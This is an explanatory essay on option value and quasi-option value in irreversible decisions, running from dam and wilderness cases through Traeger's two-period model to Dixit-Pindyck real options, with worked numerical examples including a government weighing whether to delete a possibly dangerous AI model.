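# Option value and irreversible decisions under uncertainty, with an application to emergency measures on AI

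## The problem: acting now when the action cannot be undone

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. Economists developed the idea for decisions where someone can act now but cannot undo the action, and where better information about its costs and benefits will arrive later. Their first cases involved dams, highways and wilderness. A government that suspects a new AI model is dangerous faces the same kind of decision. It can pause the model's training, take control of the computers, or delete the model.

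Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting it repeatedly until it performs well. The result is a set of numbers, the model weights, which make up the working model and which anyone who holds them can store and copy. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model and the state of its training, so that work can resume from the last one after a halt. Compute means the chips, data centers and power needed to train and run a model. Deletion destroys the weights. If it reaches every copy and every checkpoint, the developer can only replace the model by training a new one. Deletion is then an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo it, or can do so only at a cost or delay large enough to affect the decision.

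The usual rule of cost-benefit analysis is to act if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, where "expected" means weighted by probability. Suppose the government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Deleting a dangerous model is worth 100 units, and deleting a harmless one forfeits uses worth 100 units. Deletion then has an expected value of 20 units, so under the rule the government should delete the model.

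Suppose evaluators can settle the question in a month, and keeping the model switched off and under guard until then means a loss of 10. A government that waits will delete the model only if it proves dangerous. It has a 60 percent chance of gaining 100 and a certain loss of 10, so its expected gain is 50. Deleting today satisfies the rule but is still the worse choice. The rule compares deleting now only with never deleting, and leaves out deleting later, once the results are known.

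These invented figures make waiting look better than it may be in practice, because the test is perfect, a month's delay loses little, and the model does no harm in storage. If the delay lost 50, deleting the model at once would be right. Waiting can also close off choices, since a dangerous model might do something irreversible during the month.

### Uncertainty, irreversibility and learning

Waiting beats immediate deletion by 30 in this example, but only because uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. If the government already knew that the model was dangerous, deleting it today would bring 100 and deleting it in a month only 90. If the government could restore a deleted model without loss, it would delete today, bring the model back if it proved harmless, and expect 60 instead of 50. If no new information arrived before the later decision, the government would face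 the same odds in a month as today and would have lost 10 with no benefit.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, observed that the option to postpone a project has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because they can still postpone. If evaluators report after the deletion, their findings cannot change the decision, because the deletion cannot be undone.

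The information must also be able to change the decision. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) found, using a model of resource extraction, that the prospect of better information adds no value when every possible finding would support the same decision. For example, a government that would delete the AI model whatever the evaluators reported has no reason to wait for their report.

The prospect of learning more can be a reason to delay an irreversible action even if the findings will probably support taking it. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of tropical rainforest. Scientists know much less about its value as a living system than about the price of its timber, and research may show that the forest is worth less than people now believe. The prospect of that research is still a reason to cut less today, because an owner who waits can cut the trees if the results are disappointing,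 while an owner who has already cut them can do nothing with encouraging results. Similarly, a government that thinks tests will probably confirm its fears about the AI model may still have good reason to keep the weights until the results are in.

The argument favors holding off on whichever action is hard to undo, so it favors keeping a model over deleting it. Releasing a model's weights to the public is also hard to undo, because others can copy them, so the argument also favors a pause before release.

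### From parks and dams to investment

The term "option value" goes back to Weisbrod (1964), *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, in which Weisbrod considered when society should subsidize a service that does not cover its costs. People seldom use services such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit, and cannot predict when they will need them. Once an operator shuts one down, restarting it is expensive or impossible. Many people who never visit a park would pay to keep the option of visiting, but the operator collects fees only from visitors. Weisbrod called this unpaid demand "option demand". Because of it, a park that loses money can still be worth keeping.

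The cases came from American disputes over dams. In 1906 San Francisco asked the federal government for permission to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite for its water supply, and the city won after a seven-year fight. According to Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, resource economists sided with developers for decades afterwards. They counted the material output of a river project and treated love of wilderness as outside economics. John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, had himself taken this approach in a 1958 book on river development.

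Krutilla changed his mind in "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), where he argued that if people care about a wild canyon, losing it is a cost of the dam like any other. He added that preserving the canyon leaves open the option to develop it later, while developing it ends the choice. He also took from Weisbrod the idea that people who don't use a place now may still want it to be there in case they come to value it.

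A case that tested the argument was already in the courts. Several power producers wanted to dam the Snake River in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, and the Federal Power Commission had chosen one of them. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the commission. In the majority opinion, which Banzhaf quotes, the judges told the commission to consider whether anyone should build a dam there at all, and complained that the record hardly explored whether deferring construction would serve the public better than starting at once. Krutilla testified when the commission reheard the case.

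*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) contains the calculation. A traditional analyst would have credited the most profitable dam with benefits of $2.9 million a year and asked whether the untouched canyon could match that. The three economists instead expected the dam's advantage to shrink as new technology made other sources of electricity cheaper, while demand for wilderness recreation was growing fast. With a discount rate of 9 percent and middling assumptions about growth, preservation needed to be worth only about $80,000 in its first year to equal the dam over the long run. Fishing and hunting alone were worth about $895,000. The estimates of user-days and the value per day were rough, but the total was more than ten times the amount needed.

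That argument relied heavily on irreversibility, and Fisher and colleagues remarked that most of the conflict would vanish if development were reversible. It did not rely on learning, because they took the trends as forecasts and worked with expected benefits throughout. Their result shows that when change is foreseeable, a careful analyst sometimes has reason to hold back even if no new information will arrive, because the level of development that is best today will be too high later. They mentioned in passing that a decision against the dam could change if energy costs stopped falling, but they did not include the value of being able to reconsider in their calculations.

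Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of environmental damage treated uncertain costs as if they were known. They showed that uncertainty can, in important cases, lower the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs and so justify some restriction of it. They used the term quasi-option value (QOV) for the extra value that preservation gains when people expect to learn more. QOV is the value of expected learning, given that the decision-maker does not take the irreversible action now.

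In France, Claude Henry reached the same idea independently and published it in two 1974 papers, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* and *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. The second discusses a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry found that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner does not mind risk. Fisher later admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done this. Because the error favors irreversible investment, Graham-Tomasi describes typical cost-benefit rules as biased rather than merely imprecise.

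Henry called this the "irreversibility effect". Economists have since used the term for the broader claim that expecting to learn more makes the best first choice more flexible. That claim holds only under certain conditions.

Economists who study business investment reached the problem separately. A company usually cannot recover the money it spends on building a factory, but it can usually build next year instead. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used this to help explain why investment rises and falls across an economy. He argued that when events have unclear long-run consequences, firms gain more by waiting for information, and many of them delay projects at the same time. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed, which makes it especially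 sensitive to risk. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gathered this work in a book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which treats the chance to invest as a real option, a right without an obligation, much like an option to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was formally equivalent to that of the environmental economists, but others later disputed this.

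### Two meanings of "option value"

Weisbrod's option value and the quasi-option value of 1974 are different quantities, and the shared name still causes confusion. Weisbrod's is the amount people would pay to keep a good available, beyond the average benefit they expect from using it. Later research traced that extra amount to risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average. The concept is essentially static because it compares having the good available with not having it, and doesn't account for people learning or revising their decisions.

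This older option value can even be negative, because a fixed payment for security can add to a cautious person's risks. Suppose she would visit a park only in years when her health and income are good. An annual fee to keep the park open also takes money from her in the bad years, when she can least spare it and gets nothing in return. She may then be willing to pay less than her average benefit from the park. Fisher notes that economists now generally agree that this kind of option value can be positive or negative.

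Quasi-option value comes from the chance to decide again after learning something. It does not depend on risk aversion, since the government in the example above cared only about average outcomes and still did better to wait. It is never negative, because a decision-maker is free to ignore new information, but it can be small, and the losses from waiting may exceed it.

Quasi-option value is never negative when it is defined as the value of the information, but this does not hold for every quantity that economists have given the name. Graham-Tomasi prefers to define it as the tax on development that would lead someone who ignores the coming information to make the same choice as a planner who takes it into account. In a sufficiently general model, that tax can be negative. The two definitions can give the same figure when the choice is all or nothing, but they can differ when the planner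 also chooses how much to develop.

The vocabulary has also changed. Henry wrote of "option values" from the start, and many writers dropped the "quasi" from "quasi-option value" as the older concept lost favor. Fisher, who had helped to coin the longer term, uses the shorter one throughout his 1997 paper. A minister who defends a pause in AI training by its "option value" could therefore be making either of two arguments. She may mean that the public would pay for protection against a bad outcome, which requires evidence about how people weigh risks but does not depend on anyone learning anything during the pause. Or she may mean that evaluators will know more in six months, in which case she has to explain what they are likely to find out and which decision it could change.

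## Quasi-option value: the two-period model

Economists use a two-period model to work out what a decision-maker gains from learning. Two periods are the fewest in which someone can decide, learn something and decide again. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) introduced the approach. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) restated it to separate the value of learning from the value of simply being able to act later.

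### One valley, two decisions

A planner must choose whether to preserve a wild valley or develop it. If she preserves it in period 1, she can choose again in period 2, but if she develops it, it stays developed. She does not yet know what the valley will be worth in period 2 if it is still wild, because researchers are studying its plants and may find something useful. They will report after her first decision and before her second.

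Suppose developing the valley yields 10 in period 1 and 50 in period 2. Preserving it yields nothing in period 1. In period 2 the wild valley will be worth either 20, with probability 0.6, or 80, with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 44. The period 2 figures are present values, already discounted to what they are worth today. If the planner waits and develops the valley in period 2, she still gets the 50 but loses the 10 from period 1.

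Developing at once is worth 10 + 50 = 60. The value of preserving depends on what the planner can do and what she knows in period 2, so Traeger defines a separate value for each case. In his notation, the 0 in brackets stands for no development in period 1.

If the planner must develop now or never, preserving the valley means keeping it for good. Traeger writes the value of preserving it as Vn(0), with n for "never". Here that value is 44.

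If she can postpone the decision but will learn nothing in the meantime, the value of preserving is Vp(0), with p for "postpone". In period 2 she would still know only the averages. She would develop the valley then, because 50 is more than 44, so Vp(0) is 50.

If she can postpone the decision and will also learn what the valley is worth, the value is Vl(0), with l for "learning". She develops the valley and gets 50 if it proves to be worth 20, and keeps it if it proves to be worth 80, so Vl(0) = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62.

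The same definitions work for any numbers. Let P be the benefit of the preserved valley in period 2 and D the benefit of the developed one. Let B be the extra benefit that development brings in period 1. E[ ] stands for an expected value and max{ } for the larger of two amounts. Then:

Vn(0) = E[P]

Vp(0) = max{E[P], E[D]}

Vl(0) = E[max{P, D}]

V(1) = B + E[D]

V(1) is the value of developing in period 1. It has no p or l because a planner who has developed the valley has no decision left to make, so learning cannot help her. Vp(0) and Vl(0) use the same amounts but differ in the order of two steps. For Vp(0), the planner will learn nothing, so she takes the averages first and then picks the larger one, whereas for Vl(0) she will learn, so she picks the larger amount in each case and then averages.

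### The decision rule

Waiting is worth 62 and developing now is worth 60, so the planner should wait. The usual cost-benefit test favors developing the valley because it compares developing now only with never developing. The net present value (NPV) under that test is V(1) − Vn(0), or 60 − 44 = 16, which is positive.

Traeger splits what the usual test leaves out into two parts. The simple option value (SOV) is the value of being able to act later rather than never, when nothing is learned in between:

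SOV = Vp(0) − Vn(0) = 50 − 44 = 6

QOV is what learning adds to that:

QOV = Vl(0) − Vp(0) = 62 − 50 = 12

The planner should develop now only if V(1) is greater than Vl(0). Subtracting Vn(0) from both sides leaves the NPV on the left. On the right it leaves Vl(0) − Vn(0), which is the sum of the two option values. So she should act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

In the valley 16 is less than 18, and she should wait.

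The SOV corrects an overstatement in the NPV, which compares developing now with leaving the valley wild forever. A planner who waits can still develop later and collect part of the gain. As Traeger explains, if she turns the project down today, she loses only what the delay takes away, not the whole NPV. Here that loss is 16 − 6 = 10, the benefit she forgoes in period 1.

The QOV is the planner's expected saving from learning what the valley is worth. If it proves to be worth 20, learning changes nothing, because she would have developed it anyway. If it proves to be worth 80, she avoids replacing it with something worth 50, which saves her 30. This happens with a probability of 0.4, so the expected saving is 12. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derived the same expression for any case with two possible outcomes: the probability that the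 planner would want to undo the development, multiplied by her loss from being unable to.

She can therefore compare the 10 she loses by delaying with the 12 she expects to gain from learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, showed that this shorter comparison is correct whenever development has the higher expected benefit in period 2. If preservation has the higher expected benefit, the SOV is zero and she compares the NPV with the QOV.

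The usual test and the full rule lead to different decisions over a wide range of beliefs. If the amounts in the example stay the same but the probability that the valley is worth 80 varies, the planner develops whenever that probability is below two-thirds under the usual test, but only when it is below one-third under the full rule. The QOV is largest, at 15, when the probability is one-half, because the wild valley and the developed one then have the same expected value and she has no better than even odds of choosing correctly without the research.

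### Why QOV cannot be negative

The proof takes only a few lines. Whatever the valley proves to be worth, the larger of P and D is at least as large as P. The average of the larger amount must then be at least the average of P, so E[max{P, D}] ≥ E[P]. For the same reason E[max{P, D}] ≥ E[D]. An amount that is at least as large as each of two others is at least as large as the greater of them, so

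E[max{P, D}] ≥ max{E[P], E[D]}

The left side is Vl(0) and the right side is Vp(0), so their difference, the QOV, cannot be negative. Fisher and Hanemann derive the same result from Jensen's inequality. The SOV cannot be negative either, because the larger of E[P] and E[D] is at least E[P].

The QOV does fall to zero if no finding could change the decision, as when the wild valley will be worth 40 or 50 instead of 20 or 80, with the same probabilities as before. If it will instead be worth 10 or 95, the expected value is still 44, but the QOV rises to 18. The wider spread benefits the planner because she can keep the valley wild if it proves to be worth 95 and develop it for 50 if it proves to be worth 10.

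In these examples the research settles the question, which is the most favorable case for waiting. Suppose instead that the researchers reach the right conclusion 80 percent of the time. After a favorable report, the planner would expect the valley in the original example to be worth about 64 and would keep it. After an unfavorable one, she would expect about 29 and develop it. Vl(0) falls from 62 to 56, and the QOV halves to 6. Developing at once is worth 60, so she should now do that instead of waiting. A one-in-five chance of error is enough to reverse the decision, even though the research is still informative and she would act on its findings if she waited.

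The researchers must also be able to learn about the valley while it is still wild. Fisher and Hanemann consider this realistic for uncertainty about what nature is worth, since people can discover a medicinal plant by studying it, without developing its habitat. It is less realistic for an offshore oil field, where a company may have to drill to find out what is there.

### A positive QOV alone does not justify waiting

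If the immediate benefit of development rises from 10 to 15, developing at once is worth 65 and the NPV is 21. The SOV is still 6 and the QOV still 12, because neither depends on the immediate benefit. The NPV exceeds their sum of 18, so the planner should develop at once. Waiting would give her information worth 12, but she would lose the period 1 benefit of 15.

Economists have confused the QOV with the overall case for waiting. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman argued that the QOV was not always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had calculated a different quantity, the net benefit of preserving over developing, or Vl(0) − V(1). In the valley this net benefit is 2 when development yields 10 at once and −3 when it yields 15, but the QOV is 12 in both cases. Fisher and Hanemann added that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed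 that people should avoid every irreversible action, only that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting and that a planner should then weigh those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

Waiting can also reduce a project's value, because people value benefits less the later they come. In an example of Traeger's, a project costs 1 and then yields either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its NPV is 2 − 1 = 1. A delay of one period multiplies both the cost and the benefits by a discount factor, β, which is less than 1. An investor who waits without learning expects to gain β, so that is the SOV. If she learns the outcome first, she invests only when the project will succeed. She then has a one-half chance of gaining 3β, or 1.5β on average. The QOV is the difference, 0.5β. Waiting is better if 1.5β is more than 1, so she should wait unless a period's delay reduces the project's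 value by more than a third. The threshold is this high because the project fails half the time, and with the information she can avoid every failure.

In the valley, the corrective tax on development, which Fisher and Hanemann call a "shadow tax", is 12. A planner who ignores learning values developing now at 60 and waiting at 50, so she develops. The tax lowers the value of developing now to 48, so she correctly waits. If the immediate benefit is 15, developing now is worth 53 after the tax, and she correctly develops.

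The tax works only if the planner compares developing now with developing later. An analyst who subtracts the QOV from the ordinary NPV gets 16 − 12 = 4 and wrongly recommends development. He has left out the SOV, which is needed because the ordinary NPV treats waiting as giving up the project forever. Under Traeger's rule, an NPV below the QOV is enough to justify waiting, but if the NPV is above the QOV, the analyst has to add the SOV to the QOV before deciding.

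### What the information is worth

The QOV is a conditional value of information. It measures what learning is worth if the planner preserves the valley in period 1. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, so a QOV of 12 does not mean that the planner should be willing to spend 12 on the research.

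The most she should pay for the research is the difference between the best she can do with it and the best she can do without it. If the research goes ahead, she waits and expects 62. If it does not, waiting would bring her only 50, so she develops at once and gets 60. The research is therefore worth only 2 to her. If the immediate benefit is 15, she develops at once in either case and the research is worth nothing. If development yields no immediate benefit, she loses nothing by waiting and the research is worth the full 12.

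| Immediate benefit of development | NPV | QOV + SOV | Best choice in period 1 | QOV | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | Preserve | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 18 | Preserve | 12 | 2 |
| 15 | 21 | 18 | Develop | 12 | 0 |

Fisher and Hanemann showed that the QOV is always at least as large as this unconditional value. The two are equal if the planner would preserve the valley in period 1 even without the prospect of learning, or if a court had already forbidden development in period 1, since she would have to wait anyway. Fisher and Hanemann suggested that economists could measure QOV by asking planners what they would pay for information about future benefits. The question would have to specify that the planner does not develop before the information arrives.

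Published QOV figures may not be comparable, because the term has more than one definition. The OECD (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, defines QOV as the expected value of waiting minus the value of developing now or of preserving forever, whichever is greater. In the valley example, this definition gives 2 instead of 12. With an immediate benefit of 15 it gives −3, so the proof that QOV cannot be negative does not apply to it. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is also a different quantity.

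Freeman's more lasting criticism was that anyone able to calculate the QOV no longer needs it. To get the QOV of 12, the planner first has to work out that waiting with learning is worth 62, and she can then decide by comparing 62 with 60. In a later textbook, which the OECD quotes, Freeman and his co-authors concluded that the calculation is redundant for a decision-maker who already plans ahead correctly. They also warned against estimating QOV separately and adding it to the total, as if it were another benefit of nature like recreation or clean water.

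Fisher and Hanemann accepted much of this. They agreed that QOV is an output of a properly structured analysis, not an input, but defended it as a correction for the averaging error Henry had described. Traeger argues that calculating it is also useful because the separate figures show where the value of waiting comes from. In the valley, waiting is the better choice only because of the research. If the planner postpones development and nobody does the research, she gets 50 instead of 60.

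### What the 1974 papers proved

Arrow and Fisher proved that a planner who expects to learn should be more reluctant to develop than one who will learn nothing or who ignores the prospect of learning. Henry defined his "irreversibility effect" as how much the expected net benefits of development fall when the planner accounts for uncertainty and learning instead of treating the future as certain.

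Both results apply to all-or-nothing choices, like the choice in the valley. Some decisions naturally take this form, such as whether to build a ring road through a forest. The planner in Arrow and Fisher's model could develop any share of her land, but they assumed that benefits are linear, so each additional acre brings the same benefit. If developing one acre is worthwhile under that assumption, so is developing them all, and the planner never wants to develop only part of the land. Fisher and Hanemann make the same assumption in their version, mainly, they say, to get unambiguous results.

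Graham-Tomasi extended the result in 1985 to land where each further acre of development brings less benefit than the one before, and the planner can develop any part of it. He kept two periods and assumed that she learns the full truth before her second choice. He found that she should develop no more in period 1 than a planner who will learn nothing, and strictly less if she might learn something that would make her regret developing as much as that planner would.

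He reasoned that if the research favors more development, it does not matter later whether the planner developed the last acre in period 1 or period 2. If the research favors preservation, she cannot restore an acre she would like to have back. Developing an extra acre today can therefore make her later position worse but cannot improve it. Graham-Tomasi assumed that the benefits of a given mix of wild and developed land in period 2 do not depend on how the planner arrived at it, and the result can fail in more general models. Hanemann likewise warned that some of his own conclusions need modification when the planner can choose any level of development.

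### Estimates from corn, forests and a lake

Few economists have tried to estimate QOV for a real place. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a case they describe as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. It concerns a perennial wild relative of corn, found in the 1970s in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to produce a perennial corn crop, but only if the area stayed wild.

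They started from simplified supply and demand curves for American corn, in which farmers begin to supply corn at about $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that the new crop could at best lower this price to $1.25, which would bring consumers and producers a combined benefit of $6.82 billion. They also assumed that preservation had a 25 percent chance of bringing any benefit. For development, they assumed a maximum future benefit of $7 billion and a 90 percent chance of a positive benefit.

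With these assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation. Fisher and Hanemann still calculated a QOV of $0.328 billion, so developing at once was justified only if it brought at least that much more in the first period than preservation did. QOV can therefore matter even when preservation has a much lower expected benefit, but the estimate depends on probabilities that they chose for illustration. They also admitted to "cheating" a little, since searchers had already found the plant, and suggested treating the estimate as one for 1976, the year before the discovery.

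QOV had a smaller role in a study of Costa Rica's forests. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated how much tropical forest the country should keep rather than convert to farmland. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it, but that this effect was considerably less important than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer. The OECD notes that an earlier study of tropical forests by Albers and colleagues (1996) is consistent with this, but that there is too little evidence to tell whether it holds generally. A planner in that position would gain more from better estimates of the forest's current benefits than from a precise figure for QOV.

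Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008), whose work the OECD also summarizes, found a much larger figure in a survey at Clear Lake in Iowa. They asked people what they would pay to improve the lake's water quality, and estimated how much less people would pay for an improvement now if they could instead wait a year and learn more about what it was worth to them. This reduction, which they call a "commitment cost", came to more than 75 percent of average willingness to pay. It is the household's counterpart to QOV, because someone who commits today gives up the chance to decide with better information.

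The sample was only 158 people, and their answers concerned a hypothetical purchase. If the result holds up, surveys that offer an environmental improvement now or never may give a very different figure from surveys that let people wait. The value of learning also counted against the environmental measure in this case, because the commitment people hesitated to make was paying for cleaner water.

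## Real options: the value of waiting to invest

A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Suppose it is $50. If the share rises to $70, the holder can buy it for $50 and gain $20. If it falls to $40, she does not buy and loses only what she paid for the option. A company that could build a factory is in a similar position. The construction cost is the exercise price, the finished factory corresponds to the share, and the company can drop the plan if market conditions worsen.

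According to Pindyck, companies get such options from patents, ownership of land or minerals, and their managers' skills and reputation. He adds that these options make up a substantial part of most companies' market value. A company that builds the factory gives up its option, because it can no longer wait for news or decide against building. Pindyck therefore counts the lost option as a cost of investing, in addition to construction. The ordinary net present value (NPV) calculation leaves this cost out.

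### The widget factory

Dixit and Pindyck explain the theory with a hypothetical widget factory. The factory costs 1,600 to build and produces one widget a year forever, with no running costs. The company cannot recover the money once it has built the factory. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal odds, and will then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

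If the company builds now, it earns 200 at once and expects to earn 200 a year from next year on. At 10 percent interest, an income of 200 a year forever, starting in a year, is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today. The NPV is:

200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 600

If the company waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, a gain of 1,700 over its cost. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the company will not build it. Waiting therefore offers a one-half chance of gaining 1,700 in a year's time, which is worth:

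0.5 × 1,700 / 1.1 ≈ 773

The company should wait, even though the NPV of building now is positive. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives the same two values for this example, 600 and 773. The difference of 173 is the Dixit-Pindyck option value, which is what a decision-maker gains from being able to wait and learn before deciding, compared with having to act now or never.

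The 173 is the net result of a loss and a larger gain. By waiting, the company gives up this year's revenue of 200. It also pays the 1,600 a year later, which saves it 145.5 in present value, so the delay costs it a net 54.5. In return, it avoids the risk of paying 1,600 for a factory worth 1,100. That loss of 500 would come in a year's time and has a probability of one-half, so avoiding it is worth 0.5 × 500 / 1.1, or about 227.3 today.

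Pindyck worked through the same example with every price and cost halved, and calculated when the company should stop waiting. In the figures used here, it should build at once if the factory costs less than about 1,283, because the revenue lost by waiting then outweighs the protection against a fall in price. If the factory costs 1,600, building at once is better only if the probability of a price rise exceeds 88 percent. At 80 percent, building now is worth 1,200 and waiting is worth 1,236.

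The method finance theorists use to price options on shares also gives a value of 773. Suppose an investor holds the option to build the factory and sells 8.5 borrowed widgets, which she must buy back next year. If the price rises, the option is worth 1,700 and the widgets cost her 2,550. If the price falls, the option is worth nothing and the widgets cost her 850. Her net cost next year is 850 either way, so she bears no risk. She must also pay the lender 10 percent of the widgets' price, or 170, for a total of 1,020.

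Because the position has no risk, its value must grow at the riskless interest rate. If the option is worth F today, the position is worth F − 1,700 today and −1,020 in a year. Then 1.1 × (F − 1,700) = −1,020, so F is about 773.

This method requires a traded asset whose price moves with the value of the project. Pindyck notes that there may be no such asset for a product unlike any already on sale. In that case, the company can still compare the expected values of its strategies, as in the first calculation, but it has to choose a discount rate without guidance from the market. Planners deciding about a wild valley face the same difficulty.

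Pindyck also considered a company that uses a futures market to hedge against changes in the widget price. Hedging removes the risk of building now but leaves the NPV unchanged. Waiting is still better because it lets the company avoid building a factory it would later regret.

### The bad news principle

The company's reason for waiting is that the price might fall. As the table shows, how far the price might rise does not affect whether the company should wait.

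| Next year's price (equal odds) | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| 400 or 100 | 1,100 | 1,273 | 173 |
| 350 or 50 | 600 | 1,023 | 423 |
| 300 or 150 | 850 | 795 | −55 |

Raising the high price from 300 to 400 makes the project much more valuable but adds nothing to the gain from waiting. If the price rises, the company will own the factory whether it built now or waited, so it benefits from the higher price either way. Spreading the prices out to 350 and 50 leaves the average at 200 but raises the gain from waiting to 423, because building now would be a bigger mistake if the price fell. If the low price is 150, the factory will be worth 1,650 even after a fall, so the company would never regret having built it and waiting only loses the 55.

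Bernanke stated this as a rule in 1980. A company should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment proves a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the original widget example, the cost of delay is 55 and that product is 227, so the company should wait.

A high NPV is therefore a poor guide to when to invest. If next year's price will be either 10,000 or 100, building now has an NPV of 49,100, but the company should still wait. If the price will be either 160 or 150, the NPV is only 150, but the company should build now.

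The 1983 version of Bernanke's paper calls this the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, showed that it also holds when profits can rise or fall by a step in every period, indefinitely. In that model, a company should invest once profits reach a threshold, and nothing that could happen above the threshold affects its level. For example, a price ceiling that takes effect only above the threshold makes the project less valuable but does not change when the company should invest.

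What counts as bad news depends on which action is irreversible. For a government considering deleting an AI model, bad news would be learning afterward that the model was harmless. In the opening example, the expected loss from deleting the model by mistake was 40 (40 percent of 100), compared with a loss of 10 from waiting a month. The harm a dangerous model could do affects this comparison only through what might happen during that month.

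Bernanke used an example about energy to show that waiting can be the better choice even when every available investment is certain to earn a positive return and uninvested money earns nothing. In the example, energy-exporting countries have formed a cartel, and investors in an importing country do not know how long it will last. They can build energy-intensive machines, which will be very productive if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which will be moderately productive either way. They cannot convert one kind into the other.

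Investors may even stop building altogether. While the cartel seems likely to collapse, they build energy-using machines. As the cartel holds together, they become unsure which kind they will want, so they hold on to their money. Once it seems likely to last, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines. Bernanke pointed out that making all the machines far more productive could also halt investment, if it widened the gap between the right choice and the wrong one.

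Investors pause in this way only when they expect to learn something soon. Bernanke noted that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink in the near future.

### How far value must exceed cost

The price of widgets changes only once, but in most markets values keep changing, so a company cannot wait until it has all the information. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a company should invest under these conditions. In their model, both the value of the project and its cost change continuously, and the option to invest never expires. Pindyck presents a simpler version in which the cost is fixed.

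He assumes that the project's value follows a geometric Brownian motion. This means that in every short interval it changes by a steady expected percentage plus a random percentage. The company should invest when the value of the project, V, first reaches a threshold V\*, which is a multiple of the cost, I:

V\* = β/(β − 1) × I

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

The symbols are as follows:

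- r is the riskless interest rate.
- δ (delta) is the payout rate, the yearly income from the finished project as a share of its value. The company forgoes this income while it waits, just as the holder of an option on a share does not receive the dividends.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility, the typical size of the random changes in the project's value over a year.
- β (beta) is the percentage by which the value of the option rises when the value of the project rises by 1 percent. It is always greater than 1 if the payout rate is positive.

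The threshold follows from two conditions. While the company waits, its option is worth A × V^β, where A is a constant. When V reaches V\*, the option must be worth exactly what the company gains by investing:

A × (V\*)^β = V\* − I

At that point the value of the option and the gain from investing must also rise at the same rate as V increases, or the company could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. The gain from investing rises by 1 for each unit of V, so:

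β × A × (V\*)^(β − 1) = 1

Dividing the first equation by the second gives V\*/β = V\* − I, which rearranges to the formula for the threshold. The formula for β comes from the same argument as in the widget example, that a riskless combination of the option and a short position must earn the riskless interest rate. This requires β to be the positive solution of:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. Then r − δ is zero and σ² is 0.04, so β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times the cost.

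If the project costs 100, the option to invest is worth V²/400. When V is 100, the NPV is zero, but the option is still worth 25 because V may rise. When V is 150, the company would gain 50 by investing, but its option is worth 56, so it should wait. When V reaches 200, the NPV and the option are both worth 100, and the company should invest. McDonald and Siegel (1986) likewise found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

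The threshold depends heavily on volatility and on the payout rate. With the interest rate still at 4 percent, the formula gives these multiples of the cost:

| Payout rate | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 8% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

More volatility raises the threshold because the project's value is more likely to fall sharply after the company has invested. Pindyck considered volatility of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because the company loses more income by waiting. If the payout rate is extremely high, the threshold falls almost to the cost of the investment, and the ordinary NPV rule is correct. If the payout rate is zero, the company loses no income by waiting, so it never invests, however valuable the project becomes.

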